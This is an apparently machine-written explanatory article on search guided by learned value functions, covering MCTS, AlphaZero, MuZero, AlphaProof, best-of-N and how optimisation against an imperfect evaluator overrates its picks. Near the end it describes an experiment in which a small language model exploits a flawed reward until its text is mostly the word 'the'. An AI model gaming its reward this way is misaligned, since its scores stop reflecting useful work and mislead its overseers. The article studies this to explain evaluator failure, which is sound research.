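# Search guided by learned value functions, and how reliable it is outside games

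## What a learned value function is and how search uses it

In search guided by a learned value function, a program generates possible moves, steps or answers, scores them with a function learned from data, and works further on the highest-scoring ones. The technique became famous through board games and has since spread to theorem proving, program writing and language model reasoning.

The basic design predates learned evaluation. It has a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores each position the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts, and people designed its evaluation function by hand. Go programs stayed around strong amateur level for years.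 Then DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one.

*Evaluator* is the general term for a learned scoring function. Because search looks for high scores, it tends to find options that the evaluator has overrated. A game ends with a result that can be used to correct these errors. For a scientific hypothesis or a long-range plan, the result may come late, only in part, or never, so the errors may go uncorrected.

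### States, policies and values

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a clear example of search guided by a learned value function. AlphaProof looks for ways to complete partial proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The *state* is everything the proof has established so far, plus the goals still open. An *action* is a tactic, a small program that advances the proof by one logical step. The *policy* gives a probability to each possible next tactic, but it does not estimate whether the proof is going well.

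*Reward* is the score a task gives. In the simplest setup, a proof receives 1 if it is completed and 0 if time runs out first, so the half-finished proof has received nothing yet. Its *value* is the average future reward if the policy continues from here. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the chance of completion, so a value of .7 means that about seven in ten attempts from this state would finish the proof. Confusing reward with value is common enough that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts it first in a list of practical pitfalls.

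*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines the value function V^π(s) as the mean reward from following policy π starting in state s. Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a first and following π afterwards. A state's value therefore depends on the policy followed from it, so the same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 if an expert continues it and 0.05 if a beginner does.

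AlphaProof used a different reward, −1 for every tactic, so its value function estimated how much of the proof remained. When a proof split into subgoals that all had to be solved, Hubert and colleagues counted only the longest branch. Depending on the reward, a high score can mean that a state is likely to lead to a solution or that few steps seem to remain.

Once the proof is finished, a prediction is unnecessary because Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, can decide whether the proof is valid. The kernel is an *exact checker*, meaning that its result is correct by construction for the property it tests. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether a candidate answer or step is correct. Most verifiers outside mathematics and programming are learned networks that can be wrong. A *reward model* is a learned substitute for the reward, useful where no rule can compute one. Developers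 often train it on people's ratings of answers.

A *process reward model* is a learned verifier that scores each step in a chain of reasoning. It is easy to confuse with a value function because both score unfinished work. Replacing x by x + 0, for example, is a valid step in any proof, so a verifier should score it highly, but a value function's estimate should hardly change because the proof is no closer to completion. In practice the distinction is less clear, and developers use both kinds of score to guide search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search in language models, identifies another confusion, over the word "reward". A reward in training permanently changes the model's parameters, while what people also call a reward in search guides the work on one problem without changing the model.

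### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Plaat dates to 2006. The program keeps a tree whose root is the present position, whose branches are moves, and whose *leaves* are the positions where the lines of play explored so far end. Before each real move, it repeats a short routine called a simulation hundreds or thousands of times. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds during its training games.

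Each simulation begins with selection. Every move in the tree carries a visit count n, an average score Q over the leaves that earlier simulations reached through it, and a probability P from the policy. N is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point. In the rule that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give for AlphaGo Zero, the program takes the move with the highest

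Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where c is a constant that the designers set. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has not yet examined much, and it shrinks with every visit. Suppose c = 2 and N = 16, so that √N = 4, and scores run from 0 (lost) to 1 (won):

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .55 | .6 | 10 | .436 | .986 |
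| B | .50 | .1 | 1 | .400 | .900 |
| C | .60 | .3 | 5 | .400 | 1.000 |

The bonus for C is 2 × .3 × 4 / 6 = .4, and its total of 1.0 is the highest, so the simulation goes down C. The same rule then picks a move at each following position until the simulation reaches a leaf.

At the leaf, the program expands the tree by adding the new position and its legal moves, each with zero visits and a probability from the policy. It then runs the value function once to evaluate the position. Suppose the score is .3 from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C. In a two-player game, the program has to flip the score at alternate levels, since what is good for one side is bad for the other. If the leaf ends the game, the program uses the true result instead of an estimate.

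Finally, the search updates the average score of each position on the path. It multiplies the old average by the old visit count, adds the new score, and divides by the new count, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) describe in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. C had five visits averaging .60, which sum to 3.0. Adding .3 gives 3.3 over six visits, so C's average falls to .55.

One low-scoring leaf has a large effect on the next simulation. N is now 17, and the totals are about 1.00 for A, .91 for B and .90 for C, so C drops from first place to last and the search visits A next. Even a good leaf might not have kept C first, because the visit itself reduced C's bonus. To keep C first, the leaf would have needed a score of about .88.

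When its simulations ran out, AlphaGo Zero chose the move with the most visits. If the search in the example had stopped at the point shown in the table, it would have played A, with ten visits, although C had the better average. An average over one or two leaves is unreliable, and a move collects many visits only if its score stays high, or the policy gives it a high probability, as the search continues.

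The policy narrows the search to a few plausible moves, and the value function means the search doesn't have to play every line to its end. Anthony and colleagues measured how much a policy helps in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. When they added a policy network to a plain MCTS program, the new version won 97% of games against the old one, even though the network made the search half as fast. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain program gave a win rate of only 56%. Early MCTS had no value network, so it scored a leaf by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. AlphaGo combined these random games with a value network, and AlphaGo Zero dropped the random games.

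Older chess programs used minimax instead of averaging. Minimax assumes the best reply at every turn and passes the score of a single leaf up to the root, so if that leaf's score is badly wrong, the root's is too. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that neural networks make occasional spurious errors and that averaging over many leaves tends to cancel them. That is plausible for errors that vary from leaf to leaf, but if the network overrates a whole family of positions, the average over those positions will also be too high.

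### Best-of-N and beam search

Much of the search in language models is simpler than this. The state is the text so far, the action is the next reasoning step, and the model that writes the text is the policy.

*Best-of-N* draws N complete answers from the policy without building a tree, scores each one once, and keeps the one with the highest score. It therefore needs an evaluator only for finished answers. If that evaluator is an exact checker such as Lean's kernel, best-of-N amounts to trying up to N times and stopping at the first success. If the evaluator is a learned network, the program chooses using a single score for each answer, which isn't averaged with any other scores.

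*Beam search* scores partial solutions. With a beam of four, a program looking for a proof holds four partial proofs at a time. It might draw five possible next tactics for each, score the twenty resulting states, keep the best four, and repeat until a proof is complete. This uses computation more efficiently than best-of-N because it drops hopeless starts early, but it depends on the evaluator at every step and never returns to a discarded state. If a partial proof scores badly at step three and is dropped, the search cannot recover it, even if it would have become promising by step six.

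MCTS can return to a move it has neglected. In the example above, move B had a single visit and little support from the policy. If the search kept neglecting B until N reached 100, its bonus would grow from .4 to 1.0 while the bonuses of frequently visited moves shrank, so the selection rule would choose B well before then. This requires bookkeeping and many more calls to the evaluator. All three procedures use a policy to supply candidates and an evaluator to choose among them, and they differ mostly in how much the result depends on any one score.

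### How AlphaZero trained its evaluator

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, is the classic example of a program learning a value function from scratch. It extended AlphaGo Zero from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and its designers gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study.

A single neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: move probabilities p, which are the policy, and a number v, which is the value. At the start its parameters are random and so is its play. The program then plays games against itself, with a search of 800 simulations before each move. For every position it stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and when the game is over it adds the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

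(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term pulls the value towards the result of the game. The other term pulls the policy towards the moves that the search preferred. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle improves the policy because search plays better than the policy alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for the finished AlphaGo Zero in Elo points, where a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about three games in four. The network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. The visit shares therefore reflect much stronger play than the policy's own, and training the policy to imitate them gives the next search a better starting point.

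Anthony and colleagues developed much the same loop in the same year and called it expert iteration, with the slow search as the expert and the fast network as the apprentice. They found that a network trained on the search's visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the move the search finally chose. The two networks predicted that move about equally well, but the visit shares also contain information about which mistakes do little harm.

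The policy learns from the search, which relies on the value function, so a mistaken value can distort the policy and affect the next round of games. The value function instead learns from z, the game's result, which the rules determine regardless of what the network predicted.

The training target z is a real game result, but a crude measure of any single position. Every position in a game gets the same z, even a winning position that the program failed to win because of a mistake ten moves later, and this noise averages out only over a great many games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Training on z also corrects the evaluator only in positions that self-play reaches, and strong Go programs have since lost games in positions that it didn't reach.

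To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its own evaluation rated as lost. Resigning removed the final results that could show the evaluation was wrong, so the designers turned resignation off in 10% of games and played those to the end. They counted how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%.

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It looked at about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

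### Known rules and learned models

AlphaZero learned its evaluator, but it used the exact rules of the game throughout its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaZero used the rules to find the position after each move, identify the legal moves at each point in the tree, and detect the end of a game. The paper's program, MuZero, replaced the rules in all three roles with a *learned model*, a network that predicts what an action will lead to.

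One part of MuZero's network turns an observation, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move the search tries, a second part takes the hidden state and the move and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third part computes the policy and the value from any hidden state. The hidden states need not resemble a board, because training penalises only errors in the predicted rewards, policies and values. MuZero checks the real list of legal moves only at the root of the search. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

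MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set new records across a standard suite of 57 Atari video games. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. In the Atari games, more search helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there.

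When a search uses known rules, the evaluator may misjudge the position at the end of a promising line of play, but that position can occur. A learned model adds another kind of error, because the search may score a future that would never happen. The value function's training target was also less reliable for Atari than for board games. In board games the value function was still trained on final results, but in the long video games it was trained on the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's own estimate of everything after them, so part of the target was itself a prediction.

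Even so, MuZero trained on games run under the real rules, not on games simulated by its own model. The results and points from those games were used throughout training to correct both the model and the value function.

### What games supply

The most obvious thing games have that other fields may lack is a set of exact rules, and those rules don't change. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, point out that AlphaZero normally assumes the environment is the same in use as in training. In their example, an agent meets a closed door that used to be open. The value function still scores the spot in front of the door highly, and the search can waste many simulations trying to go through the door before the score comes down. City streets, markets and hospital wards change in this way all the time, and usually nobody has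 exact rules for them.

Games also end with a known score. Formal proof comes close, since the kernel can verify a finished proof with certainty, but it has no clear counterpart to losing. When a search runs out of time, the statement may be false, true but hard to prove, or true and easy for a better prover. AlphaProof partly addressed this by trying to disprove statements as well as prove them, which turns some failures into definite answers. Essays and business strategies have no equivalent of the kernel. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search helps most where the final answer can be tested reliably, as in mathematics with numerical answers or code with unit tests.

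Games also make it easy to generate large amounts of training data. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play generates the other positions for the cost of electricity. AlphaProof had no such starting point, so its developers used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Its main training run took around 80,000 chip-days. Data is even harder to get when each result needs a physical experiment. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, more than 1,300 a second, and got a correct result from each, while a laboratory whose test takes a day would not have finished one test in that time.

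## How search reaches solutions that training never showed

Search often returns an answer that appears nowhere in the training data. The answer can be a new combination of familiar parts, contain a choice that the policy rarely makes, or be unlike anything the evaluator was trained on. Only the last case gives a special reason to distrust the evaluator's score.

### New combinations, unlikely choices and unfamiliar inputs

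If a proof has thirty steps and the policy gives each correct tactic a probability of one half, the policy alone would write that proof about once in a billion attempts, so the training data almost certainly don't contain it. But the proof is a new combination of ordinary steps, and the partial proofs along the way may look much like those the evaluator trained on. New combinations are constant in Go, which has around 10^170 possible boards, and most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before.

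Move 37, which helped AlphaGo win its second game against Lee Sedol, is the best-known example of an unlikely move. Google DeepMind's history page, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy had learned from the games of human players, few of whom would have considered the move.

A low probability delays a move in MCTS but does not exclude it. Suppose all moves score equally well and the program starts unvisited moves at that same score. AlphaGo Zero's selection rule, which has the same form as AlphaGo's, then divides visits roughly in proportion to each move's probability, P. A move with P = 1/10,000 gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations. By then, with c = 2, the bonus of every other move has shrunk to about .02. If the first leaf behind the new move scores .05 better than the others, the next simulation returns to that move, and the search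 keeps returning as long as the move's average score stays high enough.

Move 37 therefore needed a very high score to make up for its low probability, as the essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out. That score combined the value network's estimates with the actual results of quick games that the program played to the end. It is harder to tell whether the move also led to positions unlike those in the value network's training data, which came from games that AlphaGo played against itself. A move that is rare among human players may not have been rare in those games.

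Two games later, AlphaGo was ahead but lost to Lee Sedol's move 78, which Google DeepMind gives the same chance of 1 in 10,000. The selection rule suggests one reason for the loss. To foresee an opponent's reply, the search has to try it further down the tree, and about 10,000 simulations would have to pass through that position before the search first tried such an unlikely reply.

An input is *off support* when the evaluator's training data contain few or no examples like it. For example, strong Go programs have lost games in positions that self-play did not reach. Search can find a new combination or an unlikely choice as long as the evaluator scores it correctly. There is no particular reason to expect a correct score off support, and extra simulations may only add more bad scores. The policy can contribute to this problem, because if it almost never plays a move, it produces almost no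 training data about what happens after that move.

### Why guidance at each step is powerful

Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the policy produces each correct step 1 time in 100. Plain sampling then needs about a million attempts to produce the whole solution. If an evaluator can identify a correct step, the search can draw about 100 candidates for the first step, keep the correct one, and do the same for the second and third. That takes about 300 draws. For ten such steps, plain sampling needs about 10^20 attempts, while the search needs about 1,000 draws.

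Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verify to Amplify*. If a policy takes a correct next step with probability at least α, its chance of completing L steps correctly can be as low as α^L. A learned verifier that filters the steps can increase that chance exponentially. The result also covers a group of policies with different strengths. One might supply the calculus in a solution, another the induction and another the geometry, even if none could solve the problem alone.

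Without such a verifier, some tasks are impractical. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs such a task from binary strings of length D, where a query to the policy reveals something useful only if it exactly matches a hidden string. Any algorithm then needs 2^(D−1) queries on average, or about a million when D is 21.

This saving depends on how well the evaluator judges unfinished work. If the search keeps the right step 90% of the time, it gets the whole three-step path right .9 × .9 × .9 = 73% of the time. It gets a thirty-step path right only 4% of the time, unless it can go back and repair its mistakes.

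Even 90% is hard to achieve, because the policy proposes 99 wrong steps for every right one. In 100 draws, an evaluator that accepts every right step and only 1% of the wrong ones would accept, on average, one right step and about one wrong one. Its accepted steps would be right only about half the time, so the search would get all three steps right about 13% of the time. To reach 90% per step, the evaluator can accept no more than about 1 in 900 wrong steps.

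Rejecting a right step does much less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the search usually only has to draw another hundred or so candidates. When the evaluator accepts a wrong step, everything after it builds on a mistake. Balcan and colleagues therefore treat the two errors separately, and they show that the rate of wrong final answers depends on how often the evaluator accepts wrong steps.

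A "right" step must also bring the search closer to a solution, since the search could otherwise take valid but useless steps forever. Balcan and colleagues note that their amplification result is most relevant where the verifier checks for progress as well as correctness.

Using the evaluator to guide search also changes the inputs it has to judge, because each step it accepts leads the policy to write a continuation that it might never have written otherwise. The difference between these inputs and the evaluator's training inputs is called *search-induced distribution shift*. Balcan and colleagues address this by training the verifier on the partial solutions that arise while it guides the policy, with an expert correcting its verdicts. They prove that training the verifier to copy an expert's recorded verdicts instead can lead it to accept many more wrong steps.

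Small scoring errors can also matter because they add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example with strings of the letters a, b and c. The task is to sample evenly from all strings that don't contain c, and the evaluator's only error is to overrate any string ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the guided sampler picks a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This would be hard to notice in a string of ten letters, but a string of 400 would contain about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift roughly as large as the normal random variation.

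Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to backtrack. At each point, their program either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the evaluator's scores. It can therefore undo a step when a later score shows that the step was a mistake. They prove that, for a broad class of evaluator errors, backtracking stops accuracy from getting worse as answers get longer.

### How far best-of-N moves from the policy

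Best-of-N scores only finished answers, so it gets none of the savings from stepwise guidance. The usual measure of how far it moves from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-N might return, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under best-of-N than under the policy alone. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often best-of-N returns each answer. The standard formula, with natural logarithms, is

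KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Taking the exponential of the result turns it back into a typical factor by which best-of-N raises the probability of the answers it returns:

| N | KL | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 368 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 36,788 |

Once N is large, each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. Best-of-N can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of N. If the policy produces an answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-100,000 will return it at most once in 10,000 runs on average, however good the evaluator is.

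The three-step example shows how much guidance adds when the number of draws stays the same. Best-of-300 has a KL divergence of about 4.7, while a guided search that reliably finds the one-in-a-million solution with about 300 draws has one of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better answer almost every time, which at most doubles that answer's probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the policy rarely produces the same answer twice in N draws,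 which is a reasonable assumption for long essays but a poor one for multiple-choice questions.

Beirami and colleagues also discuss a compromise in which the program writes an answer in blocks and picks the best of several candidates for each block. This generally achieves a similar balance between score and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates, but the program has to score unfinished text, as in any guided search.

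The KL divergence measures only distance from the policy. A best-of-N program whose evaluator gave every answer a random but fixed score would move just as far without getting any better.

### Training on what search finds

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 3,055 Elo points without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's network was therefore slightly weaker than the 2015 program when it played without search, but search made the same network far stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol.

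If a program doesn't learn from its searches, each one starts from the same policy. AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration change that starting point by training the policy on the search's choices. Anthony and colleagues note that search can find strong sequences of moves very different from those the current policy would choose. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the policy as chasing a moving target, because each improvement to the policy also makes the search stronger.

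In the three-step example, the first search uses about 300 draws to find three steps, each of which the policy takes 1 time in 100. Suppose that training on the result raises the probability of each step to one half. The next search finds them in about six draws and has 294 left, almost enough for three more steps that are as unlikely as the first three were. It can now reach a six-step solution that the original policy would have written once in a trillion attempts.

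AlphaGo Zero's corner openings changed as it trained. After 10 hours it most often played a weak move. After 47 hours it most often played an invasion that is also common among professionals, and it later favoured a previously unknown variation. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

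Wei and colleagues describe the same loop in language models, where developers use tree search to find good chains of reasoning and then train the model on them. The evaluator's mistakes can pass into the policy here too, often with no final result to correct them.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combined stepwise guidance, search and retraining outside games. Its network has 3 billion parameters. Hubert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2025 that the network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs, and then from its own proofs.

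The search converts the value function's estimate of how many tactics remain into a score that falls with each additional tactic. With a discount factor of .9 per tactic, for example, states one, five and twenty tactics from the end score 1, .66 and .14 respectively.

The developers left failed attempts out of the training data, so the value function learned only from states on the way to a completed proof or disproof. It had no examples of dead ends, although a search runs into them all the time. If it overrates a dead end, the search wastes computation but can't produce a false proof, because Lean checks the result.

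The search also had to change because a Go program can list every legal move, but a tactic is a piece of text with endless possibilities. AlphaProof draws a limited number of tactics from the policy, discards those that fail in Lean, and merges those that lead to the same state. An unlikely tactic therefore isn't in the tree until the policy produces it, whereas move 37 in Go had a branch from the start. To compensate, AlphaProof draws more tactics at states the search visits often.

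When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof's search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part fails. AlphaProof also keeps a single tree for the whole attempt, since a prover can return to any earlier state, unlike a Go program, which has to commit to a move and wait for its opponent.

Retraining made the search much more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that rate even with far more search.

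For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while working on them. Google's language model Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. It then wrote variants of the more promising ones, for up to fifteen rounds, until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trained on these and on the original problem, learning from every proof that Lean verified.

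Ordinary search moves away from a fixed set of training data, so the policy and the value function meet unfamiliar inputs. Training on variants of the problem gives them practice on similar states before they reach the hard ones.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
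|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. Extending AlphaProof's search from two minutes to twelve hours took 360 times as much computing and raised its solve rate by 10 to 12 percentage points. Training on variants raised the rate further but took a great deal more computing. Even then, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

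The 2024 IMO was a cleaner test of novelty, because the developers had stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to problem six, the hardest of the contest.

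AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including problem six, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, far longer than contestants have. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the two programs had together solved four of the six problems. Their score of 28 points out of 42 met the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold.

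Balcan and colleagues report that later systems reached gold-level performance at the 2025 IMO and, by 2026, had solved open research problems. They describe learned verifiers as an integral part of both. Hubert and colleagues had expected research mathematics to be a considerable step beyond competition problems, because it also involves inventing new concepts rather than only drawing on a fixed library of known ones.

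## Why the highest-scoring candidate is usually overrated

An evaluator can be right on average and still overrate most of the candidates that a search picks with its help. For example, a program might score three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as likely to be negative as positive. If the program picks the option with the highest score, that option's error will usually be positive. The highest of the three scores averages .85, so the program overestimates its pick by .85 on average.

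*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, though many people call it the winner's curse. The paper is about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the best. Smith and Winkler suggested that the curse may be one reason decision makers distrust the results. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors then seldom change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's simulated figures, but this pattern held.

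The curse can occur even on familiar inputs. Even if the evaluator was trained on thousands of options like these three, and its errors average zero over all of them, they won't average zero over the options that a search selects for their high scores.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose a policy draws candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55.

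True value and error contribute to the score in the same way here, so on average each makes up half of the winning candidate's score. The candidate is worth about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its score is error.

More generally, when both are normal with mean zero, they share the score in proportion to their variances:

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

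If the error has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4 and the scores have a standard deviation of √5. The best of 100 now scores about 5.61, but only a fifth of that, 1.12, is true value. A less accurate evaluator therefore produces a higher top score, even though the candidate with that score is worse on average.

### Overclaim and regret

The *overclaim* is the amount by which the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value. *Regret* is the true value lost by choosing this candidate instead of the best one available. With errors of standard deviation 1, the averages are:

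| Candidates | Top score | Its true value | Overclaim | Best true value available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | .45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | .73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | .95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

As the number of candidates grows, the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value by more, and its true value falls further below that of the best candidate available. But the true value of the choice also rises, so more search still helps here.

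A large overclaim can occur without regret. If an evaluator added 5 to every candidate's true value, the overclaim would be 5, but the ranking would still be correct. Choosing among the three worthless options also causes no regret, because none is better than the others. Conversely, regret can occur without overclaim if the evaluator scores the chosen candidate correctly but underrates a better one.

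Regret matters when a program only needs the best answer it can get, while overclaim matters when somebody uses the score to decide whether to act at all. For example, if carrying out a proposal costs 2.5 and the best of 100 proposals scores 3.55, that proposal looks profitable but will lose about 0.73 on average.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. In the example, this halves every score. The adjustment removes the average overestimate but doesn't change the ranking, so the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice.

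The ranking changes only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and another scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The formula above gives the first an expected true value of 0.6 and the second 1.6. Pessimism, the practice of lowering scores where the evaluator is uncertain, uses the same idea.

### When selection stops helping

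Whether enough candidates will make up for a noisy evaluator, as they do in the table, depends on how often the evaluator makes extremely large errors.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so normally distributed error is very unlikely to produce a high score on its own. For example, a score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first combination is about 72 billion times as likely.

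Now suppose that the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. An error above 10 is then only eight times as rare as an error above 5, while a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. So almost every score of 10 will come from an ordinary candidate with an error near 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. Let V be the true value, X the error and V + X the score. They assume that:

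- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some p > 1 the ratio t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then, as the threshold t rises, the average of V among candidates that score at least t approaches the average of V among all candidates, so candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

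By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also prove that the expected true value can grow without limit as the threshold rises. This happens if the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out a case in between, with exponential errors and a true value that can't exceed 1. Selection then helps up to a point and makes no difference after that.

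Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with N from 1 to 65,536. They gave the true values a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so the score mainly reflected true value across the full range of candidates. With normal errors, the chosen candidate's true value kept rising as N grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and then, in five of six cases, began to fall once N reached about 100 or 1,000. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never helped noticeably.

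Apart from the Lévy case, the correlation between score and true value in these simulations was about .89, which would look respectable in an ordinary test of an evaluator. But we can learn little about the few candidates at the top from a correlation over all of them. As a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of .9, it can be counterproductive to select more narrowly than about the top half of candidates. Best-of-100 selects roughly the top 1%, and doing that safely would require a correlation of .99995.

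Keeping the search close to the original policy doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the original policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. It only has to produce enormous scores slightly more often. For example, if it gives an answer that scores a million one time in 100,000, that answer adds 10 to the average but hardly changes the policy's behaviour.

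They also produced the effect in a small language model by training it on a reward with an artificial flaw, a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used the word somewhat too often. By the end, its text was mostly "the", and its reward had passed a billion.

Ordinary reward models may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. They couldn't search all possible texts for extreme scores.

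Even when errors have light tails, a higher score can also mean a lower expected true value if the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example adapted from the same paper, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores candidates worth more than 1 or less than −1 exactly, but scores the mediocre ones in between with a normal error of standard deviation 2. Candidates scoring above 1 are worth .74 on average, while those scoring above 3 are worth only .34, because most of them are mediocre candidates with lucky scores.

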